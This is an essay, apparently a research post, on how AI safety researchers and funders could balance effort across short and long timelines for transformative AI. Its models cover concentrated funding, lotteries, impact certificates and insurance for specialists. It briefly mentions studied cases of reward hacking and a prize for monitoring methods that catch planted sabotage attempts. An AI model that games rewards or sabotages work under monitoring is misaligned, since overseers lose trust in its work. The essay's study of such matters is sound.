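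Much of her map is now out of date. Her example of learning from human feedback was teaching an AI to do a backflip, but versions of that method have since become a normal part of training language models. Developers often combine several models, some of which check the others, so AI made of separate parts is no longer a fringe assumption. Experimenters now have many real cases of reward hacking to study. MIRI, whose technical work was her best example of research that nobody else was doing, has shifted towards policy. Anyone who expects transformative AI within three years now has much more reason to assume that it will resemble today's systems.

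The principle has held up better than the map, but applying it requires estimating how likely each assumption is to be true. An assumption can be neglected because it is implausible, and it may then not deserve even one specialist.

The Alignment Project, a fund launched by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2025, comes close to Krakovna's approach. It started with about £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by early 2026. It invited researchers from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, as well as people who test ways of monitoring AI. This should bring in assumptions that machine-learning researchers don't share. The fund is less clearly a hedge against uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, since new theoretical work in these fields could come too late if it arrives in 2029.

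Counts of researchers also don't show which timelines people are preparing for. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy, up from 100, so the field has moved a long way towards governance. But McAleese sorts technical researchers by topic, and someone working on interpretability could be preparing for 2028 or for 2040.

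### When a few funders supply the money

The laboratories probably spend much more on safety research than any foundation or government. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If research accounted for between half and 73% of that, and safety took 6% of the research share, safety research used about $170 million to $240 million of compute that quarter, excluding salaries. This estimate is very rough because the 6% comes from a single week just after the quarter ended, but it is several times larger than either the $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered in 2025 or the entire British fund.

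The sources aren't fully independent of each other, either. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Anthropic was among the original backers of the Alignment Project, and OpenAI joined later.

A single funder could still hedge well if it had good judgement, but nobody would make up for its mistakes. Suppose one funder pays all 100 researchers in the earlier example, where the true chance of early arrival is 40%. If the funder thinks the chance is 80%, it will put about 85 people on the short scenario, and the field's chance of success will be 0.48 instead of 0.64.

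Suppose three funders each pay a third of the researchers and can see what the others are doing. They put the chance of early arrival at 20%, 40% and 80%. The funder at 20% thinks the short scenario already has too many people, so it pays only for work on the long one. The funder at 80% pays only for work on the short one. The middle funder divides its money so that 40% of all the researchers work on the short scenario and 60% on the long one, and the field reaches 0.64. If one of the three, chosen at random, had controlled all the money, the average result would have been 0.57.

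The funder in the middle was right in this example, but real funders can't count on the middle view being right. Still, the extreme views cancel out without anyone changing their mind, and no single funder has to hedge.

This works much less well when one funder is far larger than the rest. Suppose it pays 80 of the 100 researchers, thinks early arrival has an 80% chance, and assigns all 80 to the short scenario. The small funders can assign their 20 researchers to the long one, which raises the chance of success from 0.48 to 0.52, but they have no one left to close the rest of the gap.

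A large funder can also undo the efforts of small ones. If it wants 40 people in total on the short scenario, and small funders pay for 20, it can pay for 20 fewer. The small funders have then unknowingly paid for the large funder to move 20 people to the long scenario, without expanding work on the short one. They can have more influence by paying for work that the large funder wouldn't support.

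New money won't necessarily make the field's funding more independent. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with costly decisions that include contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Shares in an AI company are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, so a fund that holds them will have plenty of money for an emergency in 2029. It will have much less if progress stalls and the world needs people who have spent a decade on slower research. If the shares lost 80% of their value, a fund that had promised two fifths of its money to preparing for the late arrival of advanced AI could pay for only a fifth of the work researchers had planned. The fund could avoid this by selling some shares early and setting the proceeds aside for that work.

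## What keeps the combined portfolio balanced

A funder can set money aside for slow research, but hundreds of researchers still choose their own work. The field's portfolio is the sum of their choices, and it can become lopsided even when each choice looks sensible.

### How a field overshoots

AI safety researchers tend to read the same forecasts, apply to the same employers and ask one another for advice. When a well-known forecasting group changes its predicted dates, everyone who relies on it has a reason to reconsider at the same time.

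In the earlier example of 100 researchers, 40 work on the short scenario and 60 on the long one. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of early arrival from 40% to 55%. The best split is now 55/45, so 15 people should move to the short scenario. But at the old split, one more person adds 1.8 times as much on the short scenario as on the long one, so if all 60 long specialists use the new forecast and ignore one another, each has a reason to switch.

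| Long specialists who switch | New split (short/long) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40/60 | 0.617 |
| A quarter | 55/45 | 0.634 |
| Half | 70/30 | 0.617 |
| All | 100/0 | 0.476 |

If more than half of them switch, the field does worse than if nobody had heard the news.

Slow responses can cause the same problem. Suppose 15 people start retraining in January 2027, and it takes them two years. In January 2028, the field still seems to have only 40 short-timeline specialists, so another 15 people start. By 2030 it has 70, and it is no better off than if no one had retrained.

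The forecast may also rest on less evidence than it seems to. 80,000 Hours describes how "information cascades" distort people's reputations. One person tells another about a bad impression of Bob, and a third person who hears it from both of them counts it as two separate judgements. Dates for transformative AI could easily spread the same way. 80,000 Hours suggests asking people for the reasons behind an opinion, which would show whether three colleagues who all expect transformative AI in 2029 have separate arguments or got the date from the same source.

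Popular career advice can unbalance a field too. 80,000 Hours admits that it promoted "flexible career capital", which encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering when they could have become experts in pressing problems. It also guesses that a community like effective altruism should spend 5–30% of its resources on gaining information, including trying out new approaches. In a community of 3,000 dedicated people, that would be 150 to 900, and 80,000 Hours thinks the real number is lower because almost everyone clusters in a few popular areas. These guesses are about a wider community than AI safety, but popular areas probably attract safety researchers in a similar way. If one funder pays for most of the work, its favourite scenario will attract people as well.

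### What a count would record

Nobody seems to know how AI safety effort is currently divided by timeline. Ord could only guess, and Delaney suggests that somebody look into it. According to Forethought, people sometimes argue that very short timelines offer more leverage because they are more neglected. That may well be true in the sense that fewer people will have had time to work on AI safety if advanced AI arrives early. But we can only find out whether fewer people are preparing for early arrival today by counting them.

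McAleese's count of researchers by topic can't settle that question. A more useful survey would ask about each person's project. The answers might look like this:

| | Monitoring engineer | Doctoral student | Treaty researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First useful result | 2028 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Most valuable if | AI arrives around 2030 | AI arrives after 2035 | Governments want a halt |
| Value kept otherwise | About half if AI arrives late | Little if AI arrives early | Almost none without a treaty |
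| Time needed to change projects | Three months | A year | Six months |
| Already planning to move? | No | No | Yes, to evaluations |

The third row matters because a simple head count can mislead. In an earlier example with one-way spillover from short-scenario work, the best split was about 76/24, which would look badly lopsided in a head count. The last row would keep people from filling a gap that others have already set out to fill.

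The survey needn't be large. If 40% of the field is working on early arrival, a random sample of 100 people would usually give a figure within ten percentage points of that share. In the 100-researcher example, being ten people away from the best split lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

Getting honest and meaningful answers to the survey would be harder. Many researchers have never chosen a scenario and would make up an answer if asked. If funders started using the results, applicants would have a reason to describe the same project as preparation for whichever scenario was short of people. This would be more difficult if the survey asked when a project will produce something and who will use it, rather than asking for a label. Leading companies might refuse to take part, and they employ many of the people the survey would most need to reach.

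### Carlie and Dave

A count can show that 15 people should move, but not which 15. One way to choose them is by comparative advantage, which means each person takes the job where they do the most good, given what other people could do instead. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* uses an example with two people and two jobs, in which the numbers are units of impact.

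| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both jobs have plenty of room, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11. Now suppose a second person in either job would add nothing. If Dave does research and Carlie does outreach, the total is 1 + 7 = 8. If they swap, it is 4 + 2 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach, because moving him out of outreach loses three units and moving her would lose five.

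This answer assumes that the community is short of people to fill positions. Suppose instead that a large community with many Carlies and Daves needs a certain amount of research. One Carlie produces two units of research and gives up seven units of outreach. Two Daves produce the same amount of research but give up eight units of outreach, so the community should move the Carlies first. Before using the example to assign people to scenarios, a director has to know whether a scenario nobody is working on needs someone to fill a position or a lot of good work.

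The balance also depends on people responding to each other. If Dave insists on doing outreach, Carlie should do research, because the only outreach job is taken. 80,000 Hours thinks a community responds well only if its members learn what it needs, act on that information, and roughly agree about what is best. Researchers who disagree about timelines may not meet the last condition. If Dave thinks late arrival is a fantasy, he won't take a job preparing for it just because someone calls it his comparative advantage.

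People in a small group can compare their strengths directly. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were both considering either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt would earn more, and decided on that basis. Comparing a hundred people across two scenarios would require two hundred scores for how well each person would do in each scenario, and most would be guesses about work nobody has tried. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends starting with the job in which you would do the most good on your own, and changing your mind if you get evidence about other people. Employers often have that evidence, so an applicant can ask them how she compares with the next-best candidate and what that candidate would do if turned down.

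Moving one person can also disrupt several organisations. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* describes a search for a researcher in which several candidates dropped out because they thought they were replaceable. Rob Wiblin took the job and stopped running the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague had to spend half his time replacing him, and the colleague's own project then needed a new director. So a person who would do slightly less good in a neglected scenario than another candidate may still be the right one to move, if she doesn't need to be replaced.

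### Topping up neglected scenarios

A funder can also pay for work the field lacks and let researchers decide whether to apply. To find those gaps, it needs to know how much effort each scenario already gets, how likely each scenario is, and what other funders plan to do.

That last piece of information is easy to overlook. Suppose the long scenario needs 20 more people, and three funders notice. They could each pay for 20 and add 60 in total, or each wait for the others and add none. 80,000 Hours saw this kind of waiting among donors who all wanted to give only where nobody else would. It prolonged fundraising and gave organisations a reason to run down their reserves or exaggerate their needs.

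It suggests that donors who agree on a need divide the cost in proportion to how much each is giving that year. If an organisation needs $100, a donor with $200 to give pays about $67 and one with $100 pays about $33. Alternatively, each donor can fund anything good enough for the community to support, until the gap closes or the donor is covering a third of the organisation's budget. The one-third limit keeps the organisation from relying too heavily on one donor.

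The first method works for a neglected scenario only if funders agree that the scenario needs more people. Funders who disagree could still announce their grants before making them, so that the next funder can see how much of the gap remains. Funders also need to ask why a scenario is neglected. It may be unfashionable, or many people may have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Funding three people to look again would help distinguish these cases before anyone funds twenty.

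### Drawing lots

Funders who choose projects by expert review can miss good ones that don't resemble work the reviewers know. One remedy is a lottery among sound proposals, which the Future of Life Institute article mentioned for AI safety. Several research funders already hold such lotteries, including the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which began its lottery in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation.

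In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin tested the idea by adding a funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's simulated landscape of hills. Scientists hold grants for two to seven years and then compete with newcomers for new ones. Completed projects lose their value, and big discoveries can make similar work less novel and open up new hills elsewhere. In one version, which represents peer review, the funder picks the most valuable proposals it can see, which are limited to those within two squares of earlier projects. In another, it picks proposals at random. In a third, which Avin calls "triage", the funder splits the money equally between the two methods, and the random half goes to proposals that reviewers can't judge.

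On grids of 100 by 100 squares or larger, the lottery produced more valuable knowledge over 50 simulated years than peer review. When the model included all the changes in value, the lottery and triage did about as well as an imaginary funder that knew the true value of every proposal. Peer review caught up as reviewers could see further, but triage kept an advantage even when they could see four or five squares. On small grids, the choice of method mattered much less. Avin averaged only five runs for each setting and warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model.

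Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, found a more specific problem with Avin's model. Scientists who lose a grant disappear from the model, and the newcomers who replace them start in random places, so a lottery constantly brings in people with new ideas. But real newcomers have usually trained in existing laboratories and work on similar things. Sakamoto let unsuccessful scientists stay for a while and added baseline funding, which gives everybody a small, steady amount. Peer review combined with baseline funding did better than peer review combined with a lottery in many situations. The best balance between competitive and baseline funding depended largely on how easily people from other disciplines could enter the field.

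Ignoring reviewers who know something also leads to worse choices. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied which of 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected should have received a few extra places. The papers with the highest average scores later received more citations than a random selection. Wang also tested choosing papers by a measure of "golden ticket" support, in which one reviewer is much more enthusiastic than the rest. With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted that year, this method did about as well as a lottery and 7.75 percentile points worse than choosing by average score.

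This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a lone enthusiast to get the best work on an unpopular scenario funded. But citations after a few years are a poor measure of whether research will help in 2040, and a crowded topic has more people to cite its papers. Wang's lottery also drew from all the rejected papers, while funders usually remove weak proposals first.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder with a complete probability model of its reviews and proposals never needs a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average of the values of its possible results, and an average can't be higher than the largest of them. But suppose a funder has one grant, two proposals and no idea which is better. Picking one outright may leave it with no chance of funding the better proposal, while a coin toss gives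 it a 50% chance whichever proposal is better. A lottery is therefore most useful to a funder that distrusts its own probabilities and wants to protect itself against the worst case.

A more basic limitation of a lottery is that it reproduces the applicants' preferences among scenarios, even though it corrects for the reviewers'. If 80 of 100 sound proposals are about early arrival, about 80% of the winners will be too. A funder could instead hold a separate draw for each scenario, with 8 grants for early arrival and 12 for late. Each of the 80 early applicants would then have a 10% chance, and each of the 20 late ones a 60% chance. Those odds would attract people to the neglected scenario, though some would only change the title of their proposal.

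### Paying for results

Prizes and impact certificates both pay people after they have achieved something. A prize needs a result that judges can recognise, such as a monitoring method that catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts. As 80,000 Hours describes impact certificates, someone who has done some good auctions a certificate for it to donors, and the buyer can sell it on. If the market worked, researchers could see from prices which work was scarce, and nobody would have to plan the whole portfolio. No such market exists on a significant scale, and 80,000 Hours isn't sure how well one would work.

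Certificates would be awkward for work that pays off only in one scenario. Suppose donors will pay $1 million for a successful emergency plan, but only if AI arrives early. If an investor thinks early arrival has a 40% chance, the certificate is worth at most $400,000 to them, even if the plan is certain to work. The investor could pay the researcher that amount now and take on the risk. But somebody would have to judge the plan years later, and if it failed badly enough, there might be nobody left to buy the certificate. Someone preparing for 2045 would have to find investors willing to wait nearly twenty years.

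Certificates can also reward reckless projects, because their price can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm, so that on average it does 5 units of harm. If its certificate sells for 10 after a success and for nothing after a failure, the owner still gains 5 on average. A prize fund would have to exclude such projects in advance, which would require the committee that the market was supposed to replace.

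### Agreeing who will move

Organisations can avoid some of the overshooting by deciding in advance who will respond to a signpost. In the field of 100, 15 long specialists could agree to switch if the probability of early arrival rises to 55%, while the other 45 agree to stay. The 15 should be people who can retrain quickly and whose current projects can continue without them.

This also limits the damage from a false alarm. If the probability of early arrival was 40% all along, moving 15 people lowers the chance of success from 0.640 to 0.623, while moving all 60 lowers it to 0.346.

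The agreement needs to name an event that everyone will recognise when it happens, and the people on the list have to be willing to follow through. Someone who volunteered in 2026 may be less willing by 2029 if they have a laboratory and three students by then. Employers could review the list every year and pay people a little extra for staying on it, much as armies do with reservists.

### Insuring people who commit

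Few people can risk spending years on one scenario if the field stops supporting them when it doesn't happen. A cautious researcher may then protect her career by splitting her time across several scenarios, which leaves her much less time for the one she would otherwise have chosen.

Suppose a five-year grant costs $500,000 and a year of retraining costs $100,000. If there is a 60% chance that AI won't arrive early, guaranteeing a retraining year to a researcher who specializes in short timelines adds $60,000, or 12%, to the expected cost. If researchers split their time evenly between short and long timelines, a funder would need about 41% more of them to get the same output under the x^1.5 rule. Guaranteeing retraining could easily be cheaper even if the true returns to focus are much smaller.

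Researchers who specialize in short timelines need retraining most, because they will still need jobs if AI arrives late. They will also all need it at the same time. If 40 people prepare for AI to arrive in 2029 and it doesn't, the funder will need $4 million to retrain them when donors may be less interested in AI. The funder should set that money aside at the start.

People preparing for late arrival need protection from changes in fashion. If a frightening forecast comes out in the third year of an eight-year project that relies on annual grants, the project may lose its funding. Wang cites research suggesting that the clearest case of a funding rule producing more exceptional work was a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. Wang also cites evidence that grant renewals at the US National Institutes of Health seem to penalise scientists who change direction. A long grant from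 a funder like that could keep people working on a scenario after the evidence has turned against it. A researcher who leaves her scenario for a good reason should be able to keep some of the money.

Long projects may also be useful if AI arrives before they are finished. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI systems could take up incomplete lines of alignment research, and that without this earlier work people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The value of the unfinished work depends on whether people can trust those systems and have time to use them. The possibility of such a handover is also a good reason to require an annual document that a stranger or an AI system could use to continue the work.

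If a funder pays whenever a project fails, a researcher has less reason to choose a good project or do it well. The funder's insurance should cover the scenario not happening, which she can't control, and leave her responsible for the quality of her work. Her employer can record her reasons for choosing the scenario on the day she starts. If a hiring committee asks in 2033 why she spent five years on an emergency that never came, it can use that record to judge what she knew in 2027, as well as looking at how well she did the work.

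### When bets damage each other

Insurance and well-chosen grants can keep several scenarios covered, but some ways of covering them undermine each other. A company that expects AI soon may try to build the most capable models so that a careful developer is in the lead. Campaigners who also expect it soon may try to persuade governments to slow all developers down. The company's progress gives rivals a reason to hurry and governments a reason to fear falling behind. If the campaign succeeds, the company loses the lead it was working for.

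Suppose a slowdown campaign alone would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by six percentage points, and an effort to lead in AI development alone would raise it by five. If each adds only two points when the other is also under way, the two together add four. A funder that paid for both to stay balanced would do worse than if it had paid for either one alone.

Groups can disagree completely about what is likely, as long as they avoid undermining each other. Some people want the field to agree on a strategy, which would remove the conflict but could also leave the field with a single bet. A doctoral student who thinks emergency planning is a waste of money has no need to stop the planners, because their work doesn't make hers harder. But campaigners have a reason to object to a company whose work can make theirs fail.

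Some conflicts can be resolved with fairly small sacrifices. 80,000 Hours considers a choice between option A, which you value at 10 and others value at 30, and option B, which you value at 11 and others value at 10. It recommends A, because you lose one unit by your own standards and everyone else gains 20 by theirs. A safety team might face this choice if it could study deception in an existing model or train a more capable one to get slightly better results. The campaigners could similarly ask for a halt that binds all the leading developers, which would disadvantage a careful company less than a halt that bound it alone. The company could publicly promise to support such a halt, though it might not keep that promise with billions of dollars at stake.

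Other actions can't be undone, and one group can take them for everybody. 80,000 Hours discusses an example from Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's paper on the "unilateralist's curse". A group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the least cautious member decides for the whole group.

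The risk grows quickly with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmful action is a good idea. If each can act alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one will take it. If they act only when at least six agree, the chance falls below one in 5,000. The improvement would be much smaller if the groups all relied on the same forecast, since they would tend to be wrong together.

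80,000 Hours suggests following the median view on risky actions. If researchers applied this rule to everything, it would end most unpopular research, including the work a balanced portfolio most needs. It makes sense to apply the rule to actions that could seriously harm other people's efforts, while leaving researchers free to do work that others merely think is pointless.

### Central direction or local adjustment

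Unlike separate researchers, a central body with enough authority could move 30 people together to a scenario that needs a critical mass, pick the ones who would lose least by moving, and forbid two projects that cancel each other out. To do this well, it would need good probabilities, a fair idea of everyone's abilities and a way to tell when it was wrong. 80,000 Hours thinks coordination is harder with many decision-makers, but that having only a few reduces diversity of opinion, and groups usually judge more accurately when they combine several views. It favours more diversified funding at present, although Coefficient Giving, a dominant funder, was 80,000 Hours' largest donor as of 2023.

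Researchers could make many of the adjustments themselves, without orders, if they had the right information. In the example where 15 of 60 long specialists should move, somebody could publish the gap and ask each specialist to move with a probability of one in four. Usually between 8 and 22 would move, and the field's average chance of success would be 0.633, compared with 0.634 under a perfect planner. People would still need to believe the published figure and be willing to act on it, and a random draw would sometimes pick someone her laboratory can't do without. It would work better to ask for volunteers and draw lots only if too many or too few came forward.

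A funder with a modest reserve could then correct the remaining imbalance. If it controlled 15 of the 100 posts and could refill them quickly, it could make the whole adjustment without directing anyone else. But it should wait to see how many people move on their own, or it will add to the overshoot.

The field therefore seems to need a central body mainly to run the survey, publish the gaps and help groups with conflicting bets agree. Researchers and funders can choose the projects, since they know more about them and won't all make the same mistake unless they copy one another. The central body would need the trust of people who disagree about nearly everything else. If a leading AI company or a campaign to stop AI published the figures, many researchers would assume it had chosen the gaps to suit itself.
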